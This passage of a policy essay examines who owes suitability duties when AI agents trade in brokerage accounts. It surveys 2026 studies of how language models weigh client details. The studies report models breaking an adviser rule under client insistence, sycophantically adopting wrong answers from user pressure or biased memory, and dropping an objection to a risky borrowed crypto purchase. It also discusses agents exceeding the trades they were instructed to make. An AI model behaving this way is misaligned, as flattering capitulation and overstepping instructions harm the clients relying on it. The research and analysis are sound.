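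Evidence from Robinhood suggests that clients' purchases can hurt them even when trading is cheap. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang, Odean and Schwarz, 2022) found that Robinhood users were more likely than other retail investors to buy shares that were attracting attention. During Robinhood's outages, retail trading fell more in those shares than in others. The paper attributes the pattern partly to customers' inexperience and partly to the app's design.

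The shares that Robinhood's users bought most heavily on a given day underperformed normal returns by an average of 4.7 percent over the next 20 trading days. A client who bought $10,000 of these shares would be about $470 worse off, which is much more than a traditional commission. This supports some of what Massachusetts alleged about Robinhood's lists, although it doesn't show that the lists were recommendations.

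Most of the users' money may have been in more sensible investments. *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* (Welch, 2022) used similar data to estimate Robinhood users' collective returns from mid-2018 to mid-2020. They mostly owned large, heavily traded shares, bought more during the market's fall in March 2020, and did well. The two results are compatible because the popular purchases on any one day made up only a small part of what users owned. Both studies relied on counts of how many users held each share, so neither measured what individual customers made or lost. The two-year period also ended in a strong recovery, which made good returns easier to achieve.

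The results are worse for leveraged products. India's securities regulator reported in 2024 that, of more than 10 million individual traders in share futures and options, 93 percent had lost money over the previous three financial years. The retired client's tripling fund is milder than most of these products, and she could lose no more than she put in, but she would be making a similar bet.

### Free advice that few clients use

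Free, unbiased advice might help self-directed clients avoid these mistakes. Utpal Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012), in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, tried this with a large German online broker, offering free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. The advice came from a computer model designed to improve their mix of risk and return, and nobody earned a commission on it.

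Only about 5 percent of the customers accepted the offer of advice. They tended to be wealthier and more financially sophisticated than those who didn't, so the people who most needed the advice were the least likely to take it. Those who accepted hardly followed the advice, and their portfolios barely improved. They would have gained considerably more by following it.

The Germans who ignored good, free advice had chosen to invest without an adviser, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. The advice also came from a stranger, without the trust that *Money Doctors* emphasizes. Someone who already asks an adviser for help might listen more. The Canadian clients whose portfolios looked like their advisers' clearly did, though the advice they followed was expensive and often mistaken.

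A simple model shows how quality, access and willingness to listen interact. Suppose a fraction *a* of savers receive advice, a fraction *h* of those follow it, and a fraction *q* of the advice is good. Good advice gains a client *G* dollars and bad advice costs her *B*. The average gain per saver is

*ah*[*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*]

Let *G* and *B* both be $1,000, and suppose that 40 percent of savers receive advice and half of those follow it. If half the advice is good, the average gain per saver is zero, and persuading more clients to follow advice wouldn't help them on average. Now suppose a stricter duty raises the share of advice that is good to 70 percent but reduces the share of savers who receive advice to 36 percent. The average gain rises to $72. If only 5 percent of advised clients follow the advice, as might happen with people like the German customers, the gain is only about $7.

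These numbers are invented, and the loss of access would matter much more if most existing advice were good. Still, the model is a reason to improve advice before urging clients to trust it, and to look for ways to help people that don't depend on persuading them, such as the target-date funds in the Oregon plan. That approach works best for savers with no strong plans of their own. The retired client has already decided on the tripling fund, so a good default would do little for her unless someone first persuaded her to give it up.

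## Who owes the duty when an AI agent places the trade

Since the spring of 2026, several US brokers have let customers connect an AI agent to an account and instruct it in ordinary English. The agent plans what to do and places the orders. The retired client could tell it to buy the tripling fund, or ask it only to make her savings grow and find the next morning that it had bought the fund. An agent can do much the same work as a firm that recommends investments or manages money, but it isn't obvious which firm, if any, then owes the client a suitability or best-interest duty.

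### What the brokers offer

Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. A customer connects an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. The agent gets a separate account, and the customer gets a phone notification for every trade and a button to disconnect the agent (Robinhood, 2026). The agent can trade only with the money in that account, but it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. A customer who has told her agent to act without asking gets no chance to object before it trades.

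On 29 September the firm announced agents of its own, built into its app. The customer names the agent, funds a separate account and picks a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the customer reviews each trade by default but can switch this off. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a standing instruction around the clock.

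By then, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and the agents were using the platform's tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes the second figure as transactions, but a tool use can be as small as a price check. The average is about 200 uses per account per day, which would be a very high number of trades.

Interactive Brokers started more cautiously. When it announced its connection to Claude on 1 June, it promised that the client would approve every trade (Interactive Brokers, 2026). That is still the standard arrangement, but on 21 October the firm added Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent submit orders without the client approving each one. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* sets out the conditions. The client needs an individual account without margin, and must first make at least 10 trades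 of $100 or more over two weeks while approving each order. The agent then trades in a separate "AI Partition" funded with cash, where it can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks.

The ten practice trades could total as little as $1,000. Completing them shows that a client can use the software, but not that she can afford to lose the money. The firm plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative to the trades. This test might be closer to the European appropriateness test if it includes questions about investments.

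Interactive Brokers plans Autonomous Trading for clients of its US, Australian, Singaporean and UK companies, but does not list its Irish company. eToro, a trading platform with many European customers, also lets clients connect agents, as Roberts notes. An EU firm that receives an agent's order for a complex product would normally still have to test the client's knowledge. A capable agent could probably pass that test for a client who understood nothing, so the firm would need a way to know that the client had answered it.

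According to *Is agentic trading safe*, by the comparison site Finder, the broker Public launched its agents on 31 March, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched its own on 11 June, and SoFi's Composer followed in late June. Finder's later article, *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake*, compares the disclosures of these firms and another broker, Webull. The table combines that article's findings with Robinhood's and Interactive Brokers' own descriptions.

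| Product | Who approves trades | Limits and controls | Who bears losses under the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer, unless she tells the agent not to ask | Money in a separate account | The customer |
| Robinhood's own agents | The customer by default, but she can switch this off | Money in a separate account, and trading limits she sets | The customer |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | The customer, for every order | No separate account needed | The customer |
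| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | Nobody, for individual orders | Cash in a partition; no margin, short selling or penny stocks | The customer |
| Public Agents | The customer approves the agent before it starts | All activity stays inside the brokerage platform | The customer |
| SoFi Composer | The customer sets trading rules in advance | She can test the rules on past data | The customer |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer sets permissions in advance | Separate sub-account; caps on capital and trade size | The customer |
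| Coinbase Advisor | The customer, before any action | Registered adviser with a fiduciary duty | The customer |
| Webull | The customer is responsible for checking orders | No separate account described | The customer |

The customer can't turn to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) for compensation either. It replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage firm fails. According to Finder, it doesn't cover bad advice or a fall in an investment's value.

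Clients can't waive Reg BI or an adviser's fiduciary duty, so a firm that owes either duty can't avoid it by stating in its terms that the customer is responsible for suitability. The terms matter most when the firm owes neither duty.

### What the controls can prevent

A separate account limits how much an agent can lose. That matters because an agent can send away everything it controls by mistake, as one did outside brokerage in February 2026. An OpenAI employee had built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Finder reports that within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 according to the bot.

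A suitability check would not have helped, because nobody had chosen a bad investment. A cap on transfers would have helped, and having a person approve each payment might have. The tools listed for outside agents in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* let them read account data, simulate an order, and place or cancel one, but not send money to anyone. An agent limited to those tools couldn't repeat the bot's mistake, although it could still put the whole account into the wrong share.

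The limits on an agent also depend on how it connects to the account. Interactive Brokers warns that a customer who links a browser-based agent gives it full control of her account "without any controls or limits". Revoking an agent's access may not stop a mistaken order, because the firm doesn't automatically cancel pending orders.

A separate account does not prevent excessive trading within it. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of terms for employees who tested the firm's own agent before release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. If an agent replaced an entire portfolio once every trading day, its turnover would be about 250 a year, compared with the guidepost of 6 for excessive trading. Even if each replacement cost only 0.05 percent of the portfolio's value, the costs would reach about 12.5 percent a year, just above the level that FINRA's guidance treats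 as very strong evidence of excessive trading. But the quantitative test covers only trades that a broker recommends, so it might not apply to any of these.

### Who could owe a duty

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, and normally owes that person loyalty. Ruppert distinguishes AI agents from human agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post he wrote as a FINRA executive vice president. Software can't owe a duty, so any duty must fall on a person or company. The candidates are the broker that takes the order, the developer of the AI, and the user, who can't legally be her own adviser.

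A broker owes the best-interest duty only if it makes a recommendation. Whether a developer owes an adviser's fiduciary duty depends on the Investment Advisers Act, which covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The Act excludes a broker whose advice is solely incidental to its brokerage business and who receives no special compensation for that advice. It also excludes genuine publications, such as newspapers. In 2019 the SEC took the position that unlimited discretion over an account is not incidental, but that some limited or temporary discretion could be.

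These rules give different answers depending on how much the user leaves to the agent.

### "Buy 10 shares of X"

If the retired client names the company and the number of shares, she has made the investment decision, and the agent only turns her instruction into an order. The order is unsolicited because the broker has recommended nothing. Nobody else has meaningful discretion, even if the agent picks the minute at which to buy. The developer hasn't advised her either, just as a telephone company doesn't advise someone who calls her broker. This also holds if the broker provides the agent, unless the app prompted her to buy that share.

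But suppose she first asks an outside AI assistant what to buy, it suggests X, and she tells it to go ahead. The broker receives the same order. If another broker had suggested X, that broker would owe her the best-interest duty. Here the suggestion came from an AI developer's product, and the developer may not be registered in any capacity. In a June letter to the SEC, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), House Democrats complained that AI firms have operated "largely outside the securities regulatory framework". If no regulator treats the developer as an adviser, nobody owes the client a best-interest duty for the personal suggestion she received.

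If the broker's own agent made the suggestion, the client asked her broker's app what to buy and it named a share. A human broker who gave the same answer would be making a recommendation, even though the client asked first.

An AI agent that buys 100 shares when the customer asked for 10 has exceeded its instructions, which is largely a separate problem from suitability. The broker may be unable to tell whether an order matches what the customer asked for. Robinhood says its support team can compare the customer's request with what the agent did. That comparison would be useful in a dispute, but the firm disclaims responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions.

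### "Rebalance to 60/40"

A 60/40 portfolio holds 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds. Suppose the retired client's $150,000 account holds $105,000 in a share fund and $45,000 in a bond fund. To reach 60/40, the agent has to sell $15,000 of the share fund and buy $15,000 of the bond fund. Arithmetic determines both orders, so they are as much hers as an order for ten shares would be.

If she holds six share funds and no bonds, the agent must choose which funds to sell and which bonds to buy. It may also have to decide what counts as shares. If a fraction *w* of the account is in a fund with daily leverage *L*, and the index falls by a fraction *d* in one day, the account loses about

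*wLd*

of its value, assuming that the bonds don't move. With 60 percent in an ordinary index fund, a 10 percent fall costs the client 6 percent, or $9,000. With 60 percent in the tripling fund, it costs her 18 percent, or $27,000. Both accounts are 60/40 on paper.

Brokers' own sample instructions vary just as much in what they leave to the agent. In one Robinhood example, the customer names two securities and the percentage of each. The firm's May announcement describes a hypothetical long-term investor who sets no target. Her agent looks for concentration risk, works out where she holds too much or too little, and rebalances. When Interactive Brokers launched Autonomous Trading, it suggested trimming any position above 10 percent of the portfolio back to 8 percent every morning, which is nearly mechanical. But its product page also suggests telling the agent to manage a list of the top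 ten AI-themed stocks and refresh it weekly, which leaves the agent to choose the stocks.

When a broker hosts an outside agent, the agent's orders are probably still unsolicited, because the broker didn't influence the choices. The agent's developer is at more risk of being treated as an adviser, since choosing securities for a particular client is a large part of what advisers do. If the broker runs the agent, the agent's choices look like the broker's recommendations when the client approves them, and like limited discretion when the agent trades without her approval. That discretion might still be incidental to brokerage if the client has set the allocation percentages and approved a short list of funds.

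### "Grow this account"

When a client tells an AI agent only to make her more money, the agent chooses what to buy, how much and when to sell. A person who accepted that instruction for a fee would be managing a portfolio with discretion, and would normally have to register as an adviser with the SEC or a state. In the EU, the full suitability check would apply.

When a client's outside AI agent places an order, the broker receives it in much the same form as an order for an investment the client named herself. The broker can call the order unsolicited because it didn't recommend the trade, but that label is misleading if it suggests that the client chose the investment.

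The developer of a general-purpose assistant has reasonable arguments against registering. It isn't obviously in the business of giving investment advice, and it may charge the same subscription whether or not a customer uses the assistant to trade. It could also compare the assistant's output to a publication, but that comparison seems weak because a newspaper doesn't read a subscriber's balances, choose shares to fit them and place the order. The case for registration is much stronger when a developer sells an agent built specifically for trading.

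Robinhood's position also changes when it supplies the agent. Its terms for employee testers stated that the agent was not an investment adviser, that a third party's model generated the output, and that the user directed the strategy and had to judge its suitability. Its terms for customers may differ. But Robinhood supplied the tools, the interface and a memory that personalised the agent's behaviour using the user's holdings and past conversations. A human adviser who copied somebody else's model portfolio would still be advising his client, so using a third party's AI model doesn't seem a good enough reason to exempt the firm.

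The registration question also depends on what the firm charges for. Roberts reports that Robinhood will charge the standard rate to use the AI models, although one OpenAI model is free until the end of the year. The firm could reasonably describe this as passing on a computing cost. A critic could call it special compensation, since the customer pays it to have her trades chosen for her, not to have them executed.

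Companies can offer automated investing as registered advisers. Coinbase Advisor is registered with the SEC and has a fiduciary duty, although Finder found that Coinbase still makes customers fully responsible for their trading. Robinhood's group includes an SEC-registered adviser that sells portfolio management as Robinhood Strategies. The retired client would be owed a fiduciary duty if she asked that adviser to grow her savings, but she could be told that all the decisions are hers if she asked an agent elsewhere in the group.

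A user who runs the agent for other people may herself need to register as an adviser. If she charged her friends a fee to have it manage their accounts, she would be much closer to the legal definition of an adviser than she probably realises.

### What happens when the user turns approval off

Which duty might apply depends partly on whether the client has set the agent to seek her approval before each trade. If she has, a broker's own agent shows her a named investment, in an amount chosen for her account, with a button to accept it, which looks very much like a recommendation. If the agent trades without asking her, that looks like discretionary trading. When she has asked only for growth, the broker has to explain the agent's choice of investment under either setting.

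The approvals setting also affects whether anyone reads a warning. Robinhood told its testers that with approvals off they might not see quotes, disclosures or other information normally shown when a person places a trade, including information the law requires. The firm added that the testers had chosen this voluntarily and could find the information elsewhere in the app. European appropriateness warnings and British acknowledgements depend on a person reading something before the trade, but an agent could click through all of them in well under a second.

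Keeping client approval turned on is the obvious precaution, but it may soon stop working if an agent proposes 20 trades a day. At 30 seconds each, approvals would take the client about 42 hours a year, and she would probably stop reading the proposals long before the year ended. The platforms advertise automation as a way to avoid this sort of work.

### Whether choosing the tool settles the matter

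Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice. The company compares an agent suggesting or making a trade to a customer asking the internet or a friend.

This is a fairly good argument for outside agents. The customer picks the assistant, pays for it elsewhere and decides what to tell it. The broker can't inspect the model or see everything the customer has asked it. If the broker were responsible for every agent's judgment, it would probably refuse to connect any, and some customers would hand their passwords to a browser-based agent instead, which is less safe than connecting an agent to a separate account with limited funds.

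Agents may also give ordinary investors something useful. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a 19-year-old who says he has increased an account from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, partly with an agent that follows large options trades. People whose agents lost money are less likely to volunteer for an interview, so his account is weak evidence of typical results, but it shows why customers might want the product. In the same article, the US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo estimates that agents could carry out around 20 percent of the platform's trading volume by the end of 2026.

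The comparison with a friend works less well for a broker's own agents. A friend usually gives advice for free and doesn't place the trade. If he charged thousands of strangers to run their accounts, regulators would probably expect him to register. Robinhood chooses which models customers can use, connects those models to their accounts, and sells data feeds for them, including a $30-a-month service for finding options trades. A customer who picks from a few models in the broker's app still seems to rely on the broker. A broker that receives payment for order flow also earns more when agents trade more.

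Other critics worry that agents lack information about their users. In The Business Times' *人工智能现可访问您的券商账户。您应该授权吗？*, Bryan Chan of the Singapore advisory firm Providend points out that AI tools are not licensed advisers and lack details of a user's income, debts and tolerance for risk. An agent that can read all of the retired client's Robinhood accounts has more information about her than many salesmen would, but it may not have any record that she lives off the money. A firm that recommends investments has to ask about this, whereas a customer who connects an agent may not think to mention it.

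House Democrats argue more broadly in their letter to the SEC that the disclaimers platforms attach to agentic trading make it unclear who is responsible. The Office of Rep. Bill Foster lists these disclaimers, including that the platforms don't supervise the agents or guarantee that their output is suitable. The signatories also argue that investors reasonably expect long-standing protections when they trade through a registered broker. They seem right about what investors expect, although customers of self-directed platforms never had some of those protections.

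### What Congress asked and what regulators have said

Seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee signed a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins dated 23 June 2026. Three of its 13 questions deal directly with duties to the client. In question 6, the lawmakers ask whether a broker's obligations, including Reg BI, supervision, record-keeping and best execution, change when an investor uses a third party's AI agent. In question 7, they ask when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer, investment adviser or associated person. In question 8, they ask whether agents, or the people who provide or control them, must act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts, keep records or take on fiduciary duties.

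Much of question 6 is fairly easy to answer. Best execution and record-keeping duties don't depend on a recommendation, so a broker should still owe them when an agent sends the order. The broker never owed a Reg BI duty on unsolicited orders, so using an outside agent doesn't take away any protection there. Question 7 is the hardest, and question 8 largely depends on it. A developer that must register as an adviser has a fiduciary duty, while one that need not register may have none under securities law.

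The letter also urges the SEC to revisit its withdrawn 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics. Because that proposal didn't require a recommendation to have been made, a regulator could have applied it to a broker's own agent without settling what counts as advice. It would have been less useful against an AI developer that wasn't registered as a broker or adviser.

The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. As of late August, Finder knew of no report of a public reply from the SEC. The lawmakers are in the House minority, so they have limited power to force one.

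Atkins had described his general approach on 4 March, before most of these products launched. According to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*, he called the SEC's mandate technology neutral and said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium". He also cautioned against answering every new technology with prescriptive mandates. This suggests that the SEC would rather apply existing rules than write special ones for agents, but it leaves unclear whether those rules make a broker or developer responsible for an agent's choices.

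FINRA has been more specific about the risks. Ruppert lists agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or lack the specialised knowledge for a task. He adds that the steps behind an agent's action can be hard to trace. A badly designed reward, the signal developers use to train a system, could also lead an agent to make choices that hurt investors. He says the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore include ones that devise and carry out trading strategies.

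Ruppert's post says FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral and continue to apply when member firms use generative AI "in the course of their businesses", and it creates no new requirements. That description fits Robinhood's own agents quite well, because the firm operates them inside its app. It fits much less well when a customer brings an outside agent, because the customer is the one using the AI.

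The best-interest rule for brokers, even if its wording is technology-neutral, won't apply if a regulator decides that the developer's software made the suggestion and the broker made none. Canada's suitability rule for full-service brokers may work better, because it applies to a trade no matter who proposed it. If the retired client's agent sent such a broker an order for the tripling fund, the broker would still have to go through the three steps before buying, and a confirmation from the agent instead of the client would defeat the purpose of those steps. But Canada exempts self-directed platforms from the suitability check, and clients are most likely to use agents on those platforms.

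## How well language models judge suitability

A firm can rely on an AI agent for suitable advice only if the language model behind it can judge whether an investment fits a client. In 2026, researchers tested this in two main ways. Some gave a model a client's details and measured how much each detail affected its advice. Others had a simulated client pressure the model and checked whether it kept to its rules. Developers release new models every few months, so the results apply only to the versions named here.

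### Which facts shape the portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, with savings from nothing to about $8.2 million and different incomes, debts, dependents, time horizons and stated risk tolerances. Each model divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

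Older people usually have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to a client's age or wealth. Ross and Lo avoided this problem with Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics almost unrelated to one another.

They then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the language model's recommendations from the clients' details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the prediction. If detail *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and the weights add up to 1, the concentration is

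*FC* = Σ *w*ⱼ²

The concentration would be 0.1 if ten details counted equally and 1 if a single detail decided everything. The measure means little if the simpler model predicts badly, so Ross and Lo also report that model's accuracy.

Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88 percent of the weight in GPT-4o's decisions about how much to put into shares, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini and 55 percent for the full GPT-5.4. Age and time horizon usually had far less weight, and income had very little. The full GPT-5.4 used more of the client's profile than the other models did, and the client's liquid assets had the most influence on how much cash it recommended.

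Requiring GPT-4o to search the web for current rates and market conditions halved the weight of risk tolerance in its cash recommendations, but barely changed that weight in its recommendations for shares. Searching also led the GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios.

These weights are averages, so they could hide a rule that matters only for a few clients. A model that kept people with no savings out of shares, and otherwise followed risk tolerance, would show a low weight for savings even though the rule protected the people who needed it. The results therefore don't prove that any portfolio was unsuitable. Ross and Lo accept that reasonable advisers would disagree about the right portfolio, but argue that the portfolio shouldn't depend almost entirely on one answer.

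Suppose a model puts 80 percent of any self-described aggressive investor's money into shares. It would put $240,000 of the retired client's $300,000 there, and do the same for a 35-year-old surgeon with equal savings. If shares fell 40 percent, each would lose $96,000. The surgeon could keep working and wait for a recovery, but the retired client would have lost nearly four years of living costs at $25,000 a year. Like the result of a badly scored questionnaire, the model's recommendation would reflect her willingness to take risk without accounting for her capacity to bear losses.

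A supervisor who reads only the client's file might not notice if her age and retirement had little effect on the portfolio percentages, because the model's written explanation could mention both anyway. To check, he would have to change those facts, leave her risk tolerance the same and see whether the portfolio changed.

### What models assume about an investor

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models from 2024 a risk questionnaire of seven questions published by the broker Charles Schwab. They told each model to answer as an individual investor, and repeated the test 100 times per model.

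By default, GPT-4o gave the answers of a moderately aggressive investor, though its answers varied the most. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered as a moderate investor and gave almost identical answers every time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were also moderate, but slightly more cautious. All three models nearly always chose a long-term investment horizon. An agent that filled in a questionnaire without knowing anything about its user could therefore give her a fairly bold profile unrelated to her.

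Cho and colleagues then assigned the models one trait at a time. The table gives the average risk scores, where a higher score means a greater appetite for risk.

| Assigned trait | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
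| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

Wealth moved the scores by 16 to 24 points, which is surprising because financial circumstances had so little effect on GPT-4o's share recommendations in Ross and Lo's test. The likely reason is that a model told only that an investor is poor has to guess her risk tolerance from that fact, but may not use her wealth much once it has a stated risk tolerance. The hard suitability cases are people such as the retired client, whose high stated risk tolerance conflicts with her finances. Cho and colleagues didn't test any combination of traits, and their age groups stopped at the 50s.

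### The same client on a different day

Relying heavily on stated risk tolerance is more of a problem because people's answers can change. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a US government survey that asked the same people about their attitude to risk in 2007 and 2009. The question offered four answers, from taking substantial risks to taking none, and 41 percent of people chose a different one in 2009.

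The researchers gave seven models two descriptions of each of 800 of these households. Age, education, income and wealth were identical in both descriptions, and only the risk answer could differ. Each model recommended what percentage of the household's financial assets to hold in shares. The table shows the average change in this recommendation, in percentage points, next to the change when the researchers sent the same description twice.

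| Model | All households | Households that changed their answer | Same description twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

On $300,000 of savings, a change of 24 to 35 percentage points would move $72,000 to $105,000 into or out of shares because the client ticked a different box.

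Some people may really have become more cautious after the financial crisis of 2008. But the advice changed by a similar amount, 11 to 18 points, in a second test based on 171 people in Basel and Berlin who answered a risk question twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest made little difference, so a firm can't make its agent weigh a client's circumstances properly just by writing the legal duty into its instructions.

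Advice should change somewhat when the answer does, because the answer contains some information. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much with a formula from the theory of psychological testing. Let ρ be the reliability of the answer, measured by the correlation between people's two answers, and let *R*² be the share of the variation in answers that the other facts about a client predict. A one-level change in the answer should then move the estimate of her true attitude by

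λ = (ρ − *R*²) / (1 − *R*²)

levels. With ρ at 0.47 and *R*² at 0.21, λ is about 0.33, so the adviser should treat a change of one level as a change of about a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times too much.

That figure assumes, among other things, that most changes in the answer were noise. If the answer's reliability were 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly match the formula, and the other six would overreact by 30 to 50 percent. The swings themselves don't depend on the formula.

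The newer models did adjust for a client's age. When the researchers gave 100 other households the boldest possible answer, the models recommended an average of about 85 percent in stocks for clients under 40 and 55 percent for those aged 60 and over, which would give the retired client some protection. But a bolder answer raised the recommended percentage in stocks by about the same amount for poorer households as for richer ones.

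Human advisers may rely less on a client's stated risk tolerance. Bakshi and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, in which one language model's advice responded to it about three times as strongly as that of human professionals and amateurs. The weaker response doesn't show that the humans gave better advice, because an adviser who recommends much the same portfolio to everyone, as many of the Canadian advisers seemed to, would also respond weakly.

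Warning the models that people often change their answer reduced the swings for most models, but people who had refused to take any risk were now advised to put 22 percent of their money in shares, up from 4 percent. Asking the client about the change worked much better. In a scripted test, a client gave an answer one level away from her previous one, and the model's advice moved by 33.5 points on average. When the adviser asked about the change and she said she had picked the wrong statement, the difference fell to 1.9 points. If she said the change was deliberate, the advice still followed her new answer.

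Real clients won't always answer so clearly. The retired client would probably confirm that she meant to choose the boldest answer, but the model would still need to check her capacity for loss.

### When the client insists

A model can weigh a client's details sensibly and still abandon its advice when she objects. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) adapted fuzzing, in which engineers feed software many different inputs to find the ones that make it fail. The inputs were simulated users with realistic problems and reasons to want a rule broken, played by GPT-5-mini in conversations of up to eight turns.

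One role was a financial adviser with four rules. The most relevant one required the model to understand a client's situation, goals, risk tolerance and time horizon before recommending anything, and barred it from giving personalised advice on incomplete information "even under time pressure or client insistence". GPT-5-mini also judged the replies. Human reviewers agreed with about 95 percent of its decisions on whether the adviser had clearly broken a rule.

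Qwen3-32B clearly broke this rule in 37 percent of its conversations, Gemma4-31B-it in 24 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 9 percent. The figures rose to 52, 43 and 24 percent when partial violations were included, such as recommending investments without considering the client's debts. Without first asking about a client's finances or risk tolerance, one model told the client to move $500,000 to a savings account and proposed a detailed portfolio.

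These percentages don't predict how often the models would fail with ordinary clients, because the method looks for failures. By the final round, 60 percent of the conversations were planned as variations on earlier ones that had gone badly. The variations do show how easily a failure recurs. After a simulated client had got Qwen3-32B to clearly break one of the adviser's rules, variations on the same scenario succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

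The rule is also limited to clients who are too impatient to answer questions. The retired client could answer every question honestly, hear why the tripling fund is unsuitable and still demand it. Ghate and colleagues didn't report separately on clients like her.

An insistent client can also start a new conversation with a chatbot that has no memory of earlier ones, whereas a human adviser would remember yesterday's argument. As with retakes of the appropriateness test, a low chance of success on each attempt may not stop a determined client.

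Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), who work for the AI company Writer, tested language models for sycophancy in *The Price of Agreement*. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers asked questions with known correct answers about financial documents. When the user rejected an answer and proposed a wrong one, GPT-5.2 still got 87 percent right, the same as before. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 83 to 71 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 89 to 69 percent.

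The models did much worse when the researchers instead added invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 49 percent for GPT-5.2, 55 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Each model acknowledged the influence of this information in fewer than half of its answers. The effect was smaller when the information came from a memory tool. Using another model to remove the biased information recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

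This matters for trading agents that remember their users, as Robinhood's own agent does. A stored note that the retired client likes leveraged funds could influence an agent's analysis before she asks for anything. But Zhao and colleagues measured errors about documents, and an agent could read a fund's prospectus correctly and still recommend the fund to someone it doesn't suit.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example closer to an insistent client. A user plans to borrow $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency. After the model objects, the user claims to have done the research and made an exit plan, and asks only for help finding a good loan rate. The sample reply drops the objection and suggests lenders, although the user never said whether they could repay the loan if the investment failed. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often models give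 in like this.

### From advice to orders

None of these studies counted trades. Bakshi and colleagues used real households' finances, but most of the clients were invented, and the portfolio tests gave each model one chance to respond. Ross and Lo's list of 20 products had no leveraged fund, so the models couldn't recommend one even to the most risk-tolerant client.

A model's advice also may not reliably predict how it handles an order. It could correctly explain why the tripling fund is unsuitable and then buy it when the client repeats her instruction. It could also recommend a bad portfolio that she never buys. Most of the German brokerage customers ignored the advice they were offered, but an agent that trades without approval places orders based on its own judgment.

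A more direct test would give an agent a simulated brokerage account, the retired client's finances and her order for $150,000 of the tripling fund. Researchers could vary her savings and how often she insists, then record whether the agent bought the fund, how much it bought and what it told her beforehand. They would also need to include clients who can easily afford the trade, because otherwise an agent could pass by refusing every risky order.

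## What an AI agent should do with an unsuitable instruction

Anyone testing how an AI agent handles an unsuitable order must first decide what the agent should do. Some might say it should carry out the user's instructions, others that it should serve her interests even when her instructions conflict with them. A compromise, borrowed from the Canadian and British rules on warnings, is for the agent to object first and then respect her decision.

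### The agent as a tool

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) distinguishes two competing models in the law of loyalty, an obedience model, in which a fiduciary must follow the client's directions, and a best-interests model, in which the fiduciary has more discretion in serving the client. US courts came close to the obedience model for brokers in *Leib* and the de Kwiatkowski case. Robinhood comes close to it for AI agents by making customers responsible for whatever their agents decide.

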